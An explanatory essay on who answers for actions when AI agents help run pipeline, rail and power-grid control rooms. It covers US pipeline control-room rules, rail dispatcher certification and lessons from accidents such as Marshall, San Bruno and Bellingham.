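# Who is accountable when AI agents act in pipeline, rail and power-grid control

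## What it means to answer for a control action

Pipelines, railways and power grids are too spread out to watch on foot, so companies run them from control rooms, where staff read instruments many miles away and send back instructions. Under law and company procedure, a named person on shift has authority over the next action and answers for it afterwards. AI agents, meaning software that uses an AI model to interpret a situation, choose steps and carry them out through tools, can now do part of this job. They can diagnose a fault, draft a command and, where a company permits it, send the command. The person on shift may then be responsible in name while software chooses the actions, which raises the question of what it takes to answer for an action in more than name.

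### Inside the control room

SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) connects the control room to equipment in the field. According to a 2023 guide from NIST, the US standards institute, on operational technology (computing that acts on physical equipment), SCADA gathers readings from scattered sites and displays them to a person, who can monitor or control the whole system from one place in near real time. At each site, a small computer reads the sensors and drives the valves, pumps, breakers or track switches. The control centre polls these computers at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example.

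A setpoint is a value that automatic equipment tries to hold, such as 60 bar at the outlet of a pumping station. A command is an instruction to do one thing, such as close a valve. PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, defined an alarm in its 2009 control-room rule as an audible or visible signal that equipment or a process is outside the safety limits set by the company. Every alarm therefore depends on an earlier human decision about where to set the limit.

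Much of what happens on a pipeline or grid never reaches a person. It helps to think of control as three layers.

Automatic protection acts fastest. A protective relay senses a fault on a power line and opens a breaker. NIST notes that such devices usually have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre. Refineries and chemical plants have safety instrumented systems, which bring a process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers often keep these systems separate from the ordinary controls so that a failure in the controls does not also disable the safeguard.

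In routine automatic control, a sensor measures the pressure, a control device compares it with the setpoint, and a valve or motor corrects the difference. These loops run all day, on cycles of milliseconds to minutes.

People supervise the automated layers by choosing setpoints, issuing commands, interpreting alarms and sending out crews. According to NIST, some processes need machines because humans cannot reliably supply the required speed and regularity, while complex systems need humans to make sure that each action serves the larger objective. In practice, human and automatic control overlap. In NIST's rail example, one SCADA system relays orders from the control centre and also automatically stops a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section.

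Human-factors researchers call the top layer supervisory control. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) summarises Sheridan's classic account, which gives the supervisor five functions: plan the task, teach the machine, monitor it, intervene, and learn from the result. On this account, people answer for the protection layer too, because whoever chose a relay's threshold did the planning and teaching, perhaps years before the relay acted. That person is usually an engineer rather than whoever is on shift when the breaker opens.

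### The company and the person at the console

The meanings of "operator" and "controller" vary by source. "Operator" means the company in US pipeline law but the person at the screen in NIST's guide. "Controller" means a person to PHMSA and very often a device to NIST. It is safer to call the firm that holds the legal duties the "operating company" and the person at the console the "control-room operator". The second term covers pipeline controllers, rail dispatchers and power system operators, whose duties differ by sector.

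The distinction between the operating company and the controller matters because the law gives them different duties. Under the pipeline rule reproduced in eCFR's *Control room management*, the company must define the controller's authority, supply the necessary information and tools, and check at least yearly that controllers have "sufficient time to analyze and react to incoming alarms". The rule treats authority, information and time as things the company owes the controller, so it would be odd to blame a controller for lacking them.

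People often confuse responsibility, authority, accountability and liability. Suppose that pressure rises on an oil pipeline. Watching that pressure is part of the controller's job, and so is the controller's *responsibility*. *Authority* is the freedom to stop the pumps without first calling a manager. If the pumps run for another ten minutes, the controller may have to explain why at a review, and that is *accountability*. *Liability* concerns the penalties or damages that a regulator or court may impose, often on the company.

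Accountability and liability also apply to different parties. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes accountability as making a person's future depend on their present decisions, and liability as giving organisations a reason to prevent and repair harm. A company can pay in full for an accident that no one at the console was in a position to prevent.

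### Four conditions for answering in substance

Baum and colleagues separate a role that someone genuinely discharges from one that an organisation has merely assigned on paper. For a control action, the genuine version needs four things:

1. Authority. The person may take, refuse or stop the action, and has the means to do so.
2. Information. The person can see and understand enough of the situation to judge it.
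3. Time. The person can decide and intervene before the harm occurs.
4. A duty to answer. The role obliges the person to respond, and someone else can demand reasons afterwards.

An identified person who meets all four conditions is an accountable human. A person can stop meeting any one of these conditions and still be listed on the roster.

**Authority.** On 13 September 2018 a routine control loop, working as designed, sent high-pressure gas into a low-pressure distribution system in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts. Its regulators were sensing the pressure in an abandoned main. As that pressure fell, they opened fully and fed high-pressure gas to the neighbourhood. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the monitoring centre of the gas company, Columbia Gas, received high-pressure alarms at 4:04 and 4:05 p.m., minutes before the fires and explosions. The centre's staff,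 in Columbus, Ohio, could not open or close any valves from there and notified technicians. *Regulator ties pipeline work to deadly Massachusetts gas explosion* (Hampton, 2018) reported from the preliminary findings that critical valves stayed open for nearly three and a half hours after the first alarm.

One person died, and the overpressure damaged 131 structures. NTSB's *Overpressurized Gas Distribution System Caused Explosions, Fires* (2019) attributes the accident to deficiencies in the company's management and oversight. PHMSA (2018) treats a control-room employee who monitors SCADA and directs a field technician to move a valve as a controller, even without remote control of the valve. Someone in the position of the Columbus staff could therefore hold the legal title of controller with no means of acting except the telephone. The staff had no remote valve to try, though the alarms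 came so late that one might not have prevented the first fires.

**Information.** The NTSB also studied accidents on pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids. PHMSA recounts that in these accidents, signs of a leak were evident on the SCADA system before the controller began to respond. A reading somewhere in the system is therefore a weak basis for holding that the controller knew about the leak. The study identified five areas for improvement: display graphics, alarm management, leak detection systems, training, and the collection of data on fatigue. The first three concern how the company presents a leak to the controller, but the last two concern the controller's preparation and alertness, so the accidents do not prove that poor displays alone caused the delays. PHMSA accepted that incorrect, delayed, missing or badly displayed data can confuse even a well-trained and fully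 qualified controller.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The final sequence of events took 24 seconds, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies. Generators producing 355 MW disconnected at 12:32:57, followed by another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 its alternating-current links to France and Morocco had disconnected.

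The voltage was too high. One remedy was to connect more shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage, but in Spain staff had to switch these manually. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers to keep the grid balanced, activated in both countries but could not stop a collapse of this type.

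Whether anyone lacked time depends on when the clock starts, because the first significant voltage variations in Spain date from 10:30 that morning, two hours earlier. But nobody who first looked at the screen at 12:32:57 could have answered in any useful sense for what followed. The expert panel behind the findings also found that many protection settings on the generation side departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the system, so decisions people had made long before shaped those 24 seconds. The panel expressly declined to allocate liability, and the Spanish grid company, Red Eléctrica, denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

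PHMSA first proposed that its rule cover anyone who monitored *or* controlled a pipeline. The Iowa Utilities Board objected that this would include every employee who checks a pressure gauge. PHMSA changed "or" to "and", which excluded staff who look at SCADA data to plan maintenance or logistics. Such a planner may notice falling pressure as soon as the controller does, but has no duty to respond operationally.

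PHMSA's planners also lack authority, because they cannot send commands. To consider duty separately, suppose a company authorizes a planner to approve an AI agent's overnight proposals. The planner has a working login, clear data and several hours to decide on each proposal, but nothing in the job requires the planner to check for them. A proposal to divert flow goes unread, and a tank overfills. The planner can truthfully say that monitoring the proposals was not part of the job, and the company may then find that it had not assigned the task to anyone.

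### Fixed programs, advisers and agents

Control rooms have relied on automation for decades, so it is reasonable to ask what AI agents change. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and eight partner agencies define AI agents as software that can process data, make decisions and initiate autonomous actions using AI models. The definition appears in their voluntary guidance for industrial settings, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Baum and colleagues emphasize the last part of it, saying that such systems pursue goals by acting, while earlier ones mostly answered questions or prepared information.

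When pressure starts to rise downstream of a compressor station on a gas pipeline, a fixed control program follows a rule that an engineer wrote and tested beforehand, such as slowing the compressor if the reading stays above a limit for ten seconds. Anyone can read the rule and work out what it will do. The program will slow the compressor even if the reading is high only because the sensor is broken.

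An advisory tool might compare the trend with past faults and display a message that a valve has probably stuck. CISA gives the example of a predictive maintenance system that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service, but cannot write to the controls. Its advice may be wrong, and a busy person may follow it anyway, but the advice has no effect on the equipment until a person acts on it.

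An agent could read the trend, look up the maintenance log, find that a crew is working on the sensor, conclude that the reading is false and leave the compressor alone. Or it could lower the setpoint at the next station upstream. No engineer wrote a rule connecting this situation to either action; the model chooses at the time. CISA and its partners point out that developers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. Removing the randomness would make an agent more repeatable but would still leave no written rule to inspect in advance. Agents are attractive partly because they can act without such a rule. One with access to the work orders might have noticed that the Merrimack Valley regulators were sensing pressure in a disconnected pipe, though it might equally dismiss a true alarm as a sensor fault.

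Whether an AI model is an adviser or an agent depends largely on whether the company gives it credentials to send commands, so the same model can be an adviser in one control room and an agent in another. In a middle arrangement, the agent prepares a command and waits for sign-off, a recorded human decision that lets an action, or a defined class of actions, go ahead. CISA and its partners advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before the people in the room notice them.

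An agent with full permissions largely meets three of the four conditions. It holds the credentials, which are most of what authority requires at the moment of action. It has processed the logs and trends, while the control-room operator may see only a two-line summary. It can also act within seconds. But it cannot take on the duty to answer. DeBardeleben, writing about scientific computing rather than pipelines or grids, observes that an AI system has no career or professional standing to protect and that prison cannot deter it. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences.

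DeBardeleben largely accepts the objection that machines have never been held to account, and that the law pursues the company rather than, say, an autopilot. But he argues that the company's accountability has to shape the controls on an agent before it acts, since otherwise the company will mainly be held to account after the harm. CISA and its partners write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which is surely right but doesn't specify which humans. When an agent chooses the next action, it must still be established which identified person has the authority to stop it, the information to judge it, the time to do either, and the duty to explain what happened. In practice, an operating company could let an agent take over the first three and leave a control-room operator with little more than the duty to explain.

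## The pipeline controller

US pipeline law defines a controller as a "qualified individual" who monitors and controls a pipeline's safety-related operations through SCADA from a control room, and who has "operational authority and accountability" for its remote functions. PHMSA (2009) added this definition to the codes for gas pipelines (49 CFR 192.3) and for pipelines carrying oil and other hazardous liquids (49 CFR 195.2). On a plain reading, the definition requires both authority and accountability, so it excludes someone who is accountable for the pumps but has no authority to stop them.

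The company decides how much authority the controller has. PHMSA first proposed a list of responsibilities that every company had to assign. The American Gas Association objected that control rooms were too diverse for one, and PHMSA dropped the list from the final rule. The rule still requires each company to define the controller's role in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. Two controllers doing similar jobs for different companies can therefore have different powers to shut down a line.

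"Qualified" is also a loose term. During the rulemaking someone suggested a standard examination for controllers, but PHMSA left the matter to its general qualification rules, under which each company evaluates its own staff. According to PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), controllers need to qualify only for the tasks the company assigns them. One person may be qualified on a single console, and another only to return a line segment to normal or shut it down in an emergency.

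PHMSA wrote its definition of a controller for people, and nothing in it suggests that software could qualify as an "individual." By inference, an AI agent cannot be the controller, however much of the controller's work it does.

### Automation and the controller's duties

In one of the FAQs (A.17), PHMSA says that controllers are subject to the control-room rule regardless of what the automation can do, even if the SCADA system recognizes an abnormal condition and puts the pipeline into a safe state with no human involvement. Companies may build such automatic actions into SCADA, but the rule does not require them to.

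This 2011 answer is the closest that US pipeline guidance comes to addressing AI agents, but it concerns automatic functions in SCADA. Extending it to an AI agent is an inference, though an easy one, because the answer does not depend on how the automation works. The controller still has to watch the line, respond to alarms and act in an emergency, but PHMSA does not say who is accountable when the automation itself takes the wrong action.

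The FAQs are not binding either. PHMSA describes them as clarifications that impose no obligations beyond the regulations. A company that can show it follows them can probably show that it complies with the rule, but a company that takes a different approach has to justify it.

### Who may overrule a controller

In 2009 the paragraph on roles and responsibilities had four items. PHMSA added a fifth, (b)(5), in 2017. In the eCFR text for liquid pipelines, it requires the company to define the roles, responsibilities and qualifications of other people who may "direct or supersede the specific technical actions of controllers". The FAQs cite a matching paragraph in the gas rule, 192.631.

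Under FAQ B.03, a supervisor who is a qualified controller may give instructions as specific as "start the second pump". A supervisor without that qualification may only advise on the general task, such as finishing a late delivery, and must leave the precise actions to the controller. FAQ B.08 relaxes this a little by not requiring people with the power to overrule a controller to be as broadly qualified as one, but their qualifications must match the decisions they dictate. A company with several pipelines must also specify which systems or consoles these people may direct.

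PHMSA considers anyone who uses the power to overrule a controller to be "in control of the pipeline" (B.07). That person is responsible for every operational action they take or order the controller to take. They are also responsible for orders not to act, such as telling a controller to leave a valve open. The company's procedures should cover what happens when a controller disagrees, although PHMSA does not prescribe how to resolve the disagreement. Companies need not give anyone the power to overrule (B.06). Those that do must settle the qualifications before the arrangement starts (B.09), and those that don't should adopt a written policy forbidding overruling (B.10).

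Paragraph (b)(5) moves responsibility to whoever makes the decision, even when the controller carries it out. A manager can therefore no longer give an order by telephone and leave the controller to answer for it. The rule works less well when a manager influences the controller without giving an order, for example by mentioning that a refinery is running low on crude. PHMSA wrote (b)(5) with qualified people in mind and has not said whether software could count as one of the "others" it covers.

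The 2009 gas rule exempts a control room that handles only distribution to fewer than 250,000 services, or only transmission without a compressor station, from all requirements except those on fatigue, inspection of procedures and record-keeping. PHMSA reasoned that these systems are simpler and that low-pressure distribution leaves more time to respond.

### What the company owes the controller

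Most of the remaining duties fall on the company. They are easiest to follow through a single shift.

At the start of a shift, the outgoing controller hands over responsibility to the incoming one. The company must have a way to record the handover and a procedure for what the two controllers tell each other. PHMSA expects a handover even after an uneventful shift, because the next controller should know that nothing happened. It also expects one when the same person will be back in the morning, since that person might fall ill overnight.

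The new controller then has to rely on the screen. Whenever staff move field equipment or make changes that affect safety, the company must do a point-to-point verification, checking every affected instrument and control in the field, not just a sample, against what SCADA displays. PHMSA expects this check on the same day for data that controllers are already using. It also treats add-on applications such as leak detection as extensions of SCADA whose information should agree with the main displays. By inference, an AI agent's summary of the line would have to agree with them too.

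The company must test its backup SCADA systems each year, along with its plan for running the pipeline manually using telephones, radios and workers at the valves. A company that would stop the line after a catastrophic SCADA failure needs only procedures for shutting it down safely and monitoring it.

To limit fatigue, the rule requires the company to schedule enough time off for eight hours of continuous sleep and to set its own maximum working hours. PHMSA's guidance for shift work suggests a maximum of 65 hours in any seven days and 14 in any 24 hours. The guidance also warns that automation can tire people, because work assisted by automation often demands sustained vigilance and repetition and can produce monotony and lapses of attention. Giving routine work to an AI agent may therefore reduce the controller's workload but make it harder to stay alert.

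Training must include simulator or tabletop exercises in recognizing abnormal conditions. It must also cover abnormal conditions that occur together or in sequence, and give controllers a working knowledge of the pipeline. Controllers must have the chance to review procedures for setups the company seldom uses. This review would matter more if an AI agent handled the ordinary setups, because controllers would then get less practice with all setups.

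The company must involve the control room when it plans physical changes to the pipeline, and field crews must call in before making changes that affect control-room operations. After a reportable accident, the company must examine whether control-room actions contributed to it and must correct any deficiencies in areas such as fatigue, procedures or SCADA.

### Enough time to react

Every calendar year, at intervals of no more than 15 months, the company must check whether controllers have time to react to alarms. For this check, paragraph (e)(5) requires it to monitor all the "general activity" that it directs to or requires of each controller. PHMSA's examples include telephone calls, shift changes, administrative tasks, security cameras, weather reports and greeting visitors.

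The purpose is to catch problems such as an alarm flood, in which so many alarms arrive in a short period that the controller cannot pick out the event behind them. Every month, companies must also review the safety-related points that have produced false alarms, had their alarms suppressed, or displayed manually entered values for too long.

PHMSA has set no uniform limit for how much time is sufficient, because pipelines and consoles differ. It also has no standard measure of workload or maximum number of alarms per shift. The company must choose its own criteria, document them and evaluate them each year. It cannot justify the present workload merely by showing that nothing has changed for several years.

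This is a reasonable way to regulate very different pipelines, but the result depends heavily on the company's method. A controller might have ample time on an average day and far too little in a critical ten minutes. A company would probably find this problem by replaying its worst hour, but not by counting alarms per month. The check would presumably also have to include any time the controller spends reviewing an AI agent's proposals, since the company requires that work. Calculating how much time the controller has for a given decision is a separate problem.

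### Marshall: the alarms that had an explanation

On the evening of 25 July 2010, a 30-inch Enbridge oil pipeline broke open near Marshall, Michigan, while controllers in Edmonton, Alberta, were completing a planned shutdown. They received alarms but had a harmless explanation for them, called column separation. When pressure in a liquid pipeline drops, a pocket of vapour can form and divide the column of oil, which can look much like a leak on a controller's screen.

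According to the NTSB's report on the accident, the control-room staff kept to this explanation through shift changes and two restarts of the line. Roughly 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, 81 per cent of it during the restarts. More than 17 hours after the rupture, an employee of a local gas utility called to report oil outside. PHMSA (2020) puts the delay before the rupture was confirmed at 18 hours.

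More data might not have helped, because staff already had direct signs of a leak, such as the lack of pressure in the line. An analyst who worked with the leak-detection software told the controllers that column separation had caused its alarms, and the NTSB concluded that staff gave this explanation more weight than the direct signs. Enbridge required staff to shut down the pipeline after ten minutes of uncertainty about its state, but the NTSB found that they had become used to not following this procedure. The agency blamed inadequate training and wider organizational failures as well as the decisions made that night.

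PHMSA's control-room rule had taken effect that February, but companies had until 2011 and 2012 to implement its requirements. Having its control room in Canada would not have exempted Enbridge, since PHMSA expects Canadian control rooms to comply where their work affects pipelines in the United States.

It is less clear whether the later paragraph on overruling controllers would have changed the outcome. According to the NTSB, the analyst offered an interpretation and the controllers accepted it, so no one had to overrule them. By inference, an AI agent that explained alarms without sending commands would be in much the same position, and its explanation could be just as persuasive.

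After the Marshall accident, the NTSB recommended team training for control-centre staff. In 2017 PHMSA added a requirement that controllers train with the people who would reasonably be expected to work with them in normal, abnormal or emergency situations. Those people would seem to include an analyst of the kind involved at Marshall.

### When the clock starts on closing a valve

On 9 September 2010, less than two months after Marshall, a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas transmission line ruptured in San Bruno, California, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The fire burned unabated while the line's valves stayed open. According to the Federal Register's *pipeline safety requirement of valve installation and minimum rupture detection standards* (2022), PG&E staff confirmed the failure at 7:25 p.m. and isolated the broken section at 7:46 p.m., 95 minutes after the rupture began.

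That document is the rule PHMSA issued in response to both accidents. It covers rupture-mitigation valves, which close automatically or can be closed remotely. According to PHMSA's *Valve Rule Fact Sheet*, companies must identify a rupture and close the valves needed to isolate it as soon as practicable, and no later than 30 minutes after "rupture identification". The valve requirements cover new and entirely replaced onshore lines at least six inches in diameter, except some gas lines in less populated areas. They would apply to older pipelines like those at Marshall and San Bruno only when the company replaced the pipe. Where a site cannot take such a valve, a company may use an equivalent technology.

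The 30-minute limit starts when the rupture is identified, which can be long after it happens. At San Bruno, PG&E took about 74 minutes to confirm the failure and another 21 to isolate it. If identification meant confirmation, PG&E would have met the limit with nine minutes to spare. At Marshall, the 30 minutes would not have started until the day after the rupture.

Other parts of the rule make that reading harder to defend. A company must normally treat an unexplained pressure loss of more than 10 per cent within 15 minutes as a sign of a possible rupture. A rupture counts as identified once the company has enough information to reasonably determine that it has happened, even if no one has drawn that conclusion. An inspector could argue that Enbridge had enough information during the first evening, and the company might reply that column separation was a reasonable diagnosis at the time.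 Whether the company met the deadline could therefore depend on how sound the controller's judgment was.

The liquid-pipeline version, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, puts identification and full closure under the same 30-minute limit. A company can get an exception by showing PHMSA that closing a particular valve would endanger the public. So the fastest closure is not always the safest action, which is one reason to want a person's judgment in the decision.

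In April 2026, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) proposed giving companies 90 days, instead of the current 14, to make the valves operational after a new or replaced section starts operating. Two gas trade associations had asked for the change. PHMSA agreed that bad weather and the work of connecting valves to SCADA could make the 14-day deadline hard to meet, and estimated the savings at $20,877 a year. The proposal would not change the 30-minute limit. Targeted News Service reported in July that the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, had submitted a comment opposing the proposal.

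Under the proposal, a controller might operate a new section for up to 90 days before its rupture-mitigation valves work as intended, although PHMSA expects most companies to have them working sooner. *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings* (Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim, 2026) describes a separate proposal from the same day that would reduce inspections of the main valves on liquid pipelines from twice a year to once a year.

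### Bellingham: the screen that stopped responding

Unlike the Marshall controllers, who misread a working SCADA system, controllers at the Olympic Pipe Line Company had SCADA computers that stopped responding to commands on 10 June 1999. Pressure was building at the time in a 16-inch gasoline line through Bellingham, Washington. The line ruptured and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek in a city park. The fuel ignited roughly an hour and a half later. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

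The NTSB traced the rupture to several causes. An excavation contractor had damaged the pipe years before, and Olympic had misjudged the results of later inspections. A valve at a new facility downstream had repeatedly closed when it should not have, and Olympic had not corrected the problem. The NTSB also faulted Olympic's practice of doing database work on the SCADA system while controllers were using it to run the pipeline. It concluded that the controller could probably have prevented the pressure rise that broke the pipe if the computers had kept responding. After the system recovered, controllers restarted the line before they realized it was leaking.

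Under the four conditions for answering for an action, the controller at Bellingham had formal authority and a duty to answer. But the controller lost the means to use that authority when it was needed, because of work someone else was doing on the computers.

Five weeks later the federal pipeline regulator issued an advisory on interruptions to SCADA, and the advisory is still on PHMSA's list of key control-room documents. PHMSA proposed that companies track SCADA maintenance and coordinate SCADA changes in advance, but it left both requirements out of the binding rule issued a decade later. The rule's provisions on managing change begin with a broad duty to coordinate anything that could affect control-room operations, then list measures directed mainly at physical changes to equipment or configuration. An update to an AI agent's model is not a physical change. It would presumably fall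 under the broad duty, but a company could dispute how much the specific measures require.

Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges against Olympic, the company that managed its pipeline, and three Olympic employees: a vice president, the control-centre supervisor and a controller. All three employees pleaded guilty. The vice president and the supervisor received custodial sentences, and the controller received probation.

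The person at the console faced personal liability even though the computers had failed during the emergency, but the heavier penalties went to the people who had more power over training and working practices. The prosecution also hindered the safety investigation, because several employees declined to answer the NTSB's questions while they faced possible charges. Liability can therefore hinder accountability in the ordinary sense of explaining what happened.

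### A named executive

Since 2013, Canada's federal Onshore Pipeline Regulations have required each company to appoint in advance an "accountable officer" more senior than the pipeline controller. The officer must ensure that the company's management system and safety programs exist and work, and the company must give the officer authority over the staff and money needed for this. The officer signs a statement accepting the role. Each year the company must also complete a report, signed by the officer, on how the management system has performed and what the company has done about its deficiencies. The regulator automatically receives the officer's statement that the company has completed the report, but not the report itself.

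PHMSA considered something similar in 2008, when it proposed that a senior executive certify each year that the company had reviewed controller training, used only qualified controllers, continued to address fatigue, and complied with the rule. Industry groups opposed the idea. Some pointed out that lower-level managers would do the checking, and the interstate gas pipeline association saw no demonstrable safety benefit, though it conceded that certification could increase confidence and oversight. PHMSA accepted that lower-level managers would probably do the checking and that parts of the proposal were unclear. The final rule instead requires companies to submit their control-room procedures to regulators on request.

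The objection about lower-level managers is correct, but there still seems to be a reason to require an executive's signature. Few executives could verify a SCADA display themselves, but they can hire another controller, postpone a software installation or pay for a simulator, which most controllers cannot do. An executive who has to sign is at least likely to ask whether someone has done the checking.

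But an accountable officer cannot replace the accountable human at the console. When pressure falls, the officer will usually be elsewhere, without the information or time to judge a particular command. The Canadian role is better suited to decisions made months earlier, such as whether to let an AI agent operate valves. Under the US rule, a company could make that decision without any named executive having to sign for it.

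### AI in the control-room rules

PHMSA has not issued control-room rules or guidance specific to AI, and its list of key documents had no item on the subject in June 2026. The agency published 40 rulemakings on 24 April 2026, but none of the ten proposed rules that Hainline and colleagues summarize would change the controller's duties. World Pipelines reported in July 2025 that an enforcement memo had made control-room management and leak detection one of five priorities for inspectors. If those inspectors find an AI agent in a control room, they will have to judge it against rules written for people and conventional automation.

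The existing rules fit fairly well when an AI agent works alongside a controller. They keep the controller's duties in place, require accurate displays and make the company account for the workload. They fit much less well if a company wants to do without the controller. The control-room rule applies to companies that have "a controller working in a control room", and its definition of a control room assumes that people staff it. Read literally, the rule would have no controller to protect or constrain if a company handed the whole job to an agent. PHMSA would be very unlikely to accept this result, and other pipeline safety rules would still apply, but the agency has not had to say so.

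A company that is unsure how the rules apply can ask PHMSA for a written interpretation. Under one of the April 2026 rules, it can now also request a declaratory order to settle a controversy or uncertainty. PHMSA must post requests for interpretation on its website and allow public comment, so other companies and people who live near their pipelines could see and respond to the questions.

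## The rail dispatcher, train driver and track supervisor

Rail law divides authority over the next action by task, whereas pipeline law gives it to one controller. In the United States, a dispatcher decides which train may use which track, a locomotive engineer drives the train, and a roadway worker in charge protects the people working on the track. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the rail safety regulator, covers dispatchers in part 245 of the federal code, engineers in part 240 and track workers in part 214.

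Part 245, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, defines a dispatcher as "any individual who dispatches", regardless of job title. Dispatching includes controlling a train by giving it permission to move or setting its route through the signals, controlling who occupies a track, and issuing mandatory directives such as speed restrictions. Field staff who only carry out a dispatcher's instruction are not dispatching.

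By inference, a person who approves a route proposed by an AI agent is a dispatcher, because the approval lets the train move. An agent that sets the route by itself is not a dispatcher, because it is not an individual. Part 245 also exempts railroads where dispatchers perform no dispatching tasks, so a railroad that handed all its dispatching to software would be exempt, which is much the same gap as in the pipeline rule. Such a railroad would still have trouble with Part 214, whose procedure for closing a track depends on a human dispatcher.

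### One track closure, from request to release

Suppose a crew has to replace a cracked rail between mileposts 41 and 44 on a main line. Under a procedure called exclusive track occupancy, the dispatcher keeps trains off that stretch and gives control of it to one roadway worker in charge. eCFR's *Railroad Workplace Safety* specifies who must confirm what.

The crew first gets a briefing on how the railroad will protect them, what is happening on adjacent tracks, and how to reach the worker in charge. The briefing is complete only when the workers acknowledge that they understand it.

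The worker in charge then asks the dispatcher for the track. If the dispatcher grants it by radio or telephone, the worker writes the authority down and repeats it back for the dispatcher to verify. The dispatcher makes a separate record. The worker keeps the authority, on paper or on a screen, for as long as the closure lasts. The limits of the closed track must be physical features that a train driver can identify, such as a stop signal or a milepost sign. The dispatcher also applies a blocking device, which prevents the use of a switch or signal or restricts access to the section of track.

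If the dispatcher issues the authority while a freight train is still running through the section, the authority takes effect only after the worker in charge confirms that the train has passed the work site. The worker can confirm this by seeing the train, calling its crew or asking the dispatcher, and must write down the engine number and the time.

Before anyone steps onto the track, the worker in charge tells each crew member which protection applies. Anyone who doubts in good faith that the protection complies with the railroad's rules has an absolute right to stay off the track until someone resolves the challenge. During the work, a train may move inside the limits only under the direction of the worker in charge, even if the dispatcher has given it permission. The train must normally run at restricted speed, no faster than 20 mph and slowly enough to stop within half the distance the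 engineer can see.

When the rail is in place, the worker in charge notifies everyone affected. The worker may not release the limits until the whole crew has left the track or has a lookout to warn them of trains. The dispatcher may remove the blocking and send the next train only after the release.

Most of these steps guard against one person mishearing or forgetting something, and are less effective when both people make the same mistake. FRA's *Information Guide on Positive Train Control* (2022) describes a worker who asked for protection on the wrong main track. A careful read-back would have confirmed the wrong track. Since 2018, larger railroads and passenger lines have had to add another safeguard on signalled track where crews depend on the dispatcher for signal protection. The railroads may choose technology, training, supervision or a procedure.

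Under Part 214, a train dispatcher or control operator grants the authority. The rule defines both as railroad employees, and an employee as an individual. This implies that an AI agent could draft the authority and send it to the worker's screen, since the rule allows data transmission, but a human employee would still have to grant it.

### Certificates and how people lose them

FRA's *Certification of Dispatchers* (2024) extended to dispatchers the certification requirement that already applied to engineers and conductors. The railroad issues each certificate under an FRA-approved program, for up to three years. It must first check the candidate's training, knowledge, eyesight, hearing, safety record and any substance abuse. It must also train its dispatchers on new dispatching technology, which would presumably include an AI agent, before putting that technology into service.

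A railroad can revoke a dispatcher's certificate for seven kinds of violation, listed in part 245 as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Several concern the closure just described, including failing to apply blocking, removing it before the worker in charge releases the track, and letting a train in without that worker's permission. Others include failing to issue a speed restriction properly and breaking the alcohol and drug rules.

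A dispatcher loses certification for 30 days after a first violation, six months after a second within 24 months, one year after a third within 36 months, and three years after a fourth. Mistakes made during a properly conducted compliance test also count. Alcohol and drug violations have separate rules.

The railroad suspends the certificate as soon as it has reliable information about a violation, and the dispatcher is entitled to a hearing at which the railroad bears the burden of proof. FRA can fine individuals only for wilful violations. Revocation does not require wilfulness, so it is the penalty most likely to follow an honest mistake.

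But the railroad must not revoke a certificate if an "intervening cause" prevented or materially impaired the dispatcher's ability to comply. This suggests that a dispatcher whose screen displayed false information would have a strong defence, much stronger than that of a dispatcher who accepted an AI agent's bad recommendation when the next screen showed correct information. FRA has not addressed either case.

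Under Part 245, some dispatchers also answer for another person's decisions. A "dispatcher pilot" is a dispatcher, qualified on a territory, who oversees an employee still qualifying for that territory or position. If the employee commits a listed violation and the pilot does not take appropriate action to prevent it, the pilot loses their certificate too. The pilot need not prevent the violation "at all costs", and a warning may be enough. This arrangement may fit an AI agent less well, because a human trainee can be expected to understand the warning and eventually to qualify.

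### The proposal to abolish dispatcher certification

On 15 May 2026, FRA proposed to rescind the entire dispatcher certification rule, Part 245. FRA's *Certification of Dispatchers; Extension of Comment Period* (2026) gave the public another 30 days to respond. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on 21 August, according to CustomsMobile's *Procedures for Obtaining and Evaluating Motor Vehicle Driving Record Data*.

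FRA's own figures support rescinding the rule. In 2024 the agency estimated that certification would cost $5.4 million over ten years and produce $0.6 million in benefits. It assumed the rule would prevent 30 per cent of the accidents that dispatchers caused or probably caused, and 10 per cent of those they may have contributed to. The benefit estimate leaves out environmental damage, lost freight, train delays and some other accident costs, so it could be too low.

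Four railroad associations support the proposal. In their joint comment, *Certification of Dispatchers* (AAR, ASLRRA, APTA and CRC, 2026), they argue that dispatchers pose no systemic risk and that existing rules already cover their training. They also object that a contractor who dispatches for several small railroads would need a certificate from each. They point out that the rate of train collisions has fallen by 65.5 per cent since 2000, but that figure does not separate the dispatchers' contribution from that of better technology.

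The dispatchers' union takes the opposite view. ATDA's *American Train Dispatchers Association Expresses concern with FRA's Move* (2026) argues that railroads' growing dependence on centralized and computer-aided dispatching calls for more federal oversight. Neither side has shown how certification affects error rates. That would be hard to show, because the associations say FRA has paused its review of certification programs and is using its discretion not to enforce the rule.

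If FRA rescinds part 245, dispatchers will still have to follow the track-closure procedure, and railroads will still be able to discipline them. But the federal rules on revocation, the intervening-cause defence and the pilot's duty will no longer apply. This would be a bad time to lose the pilot's duty, because it is one of the few provisions in any of the three sectors that specify how much a supervisor must do about someone else's decision.

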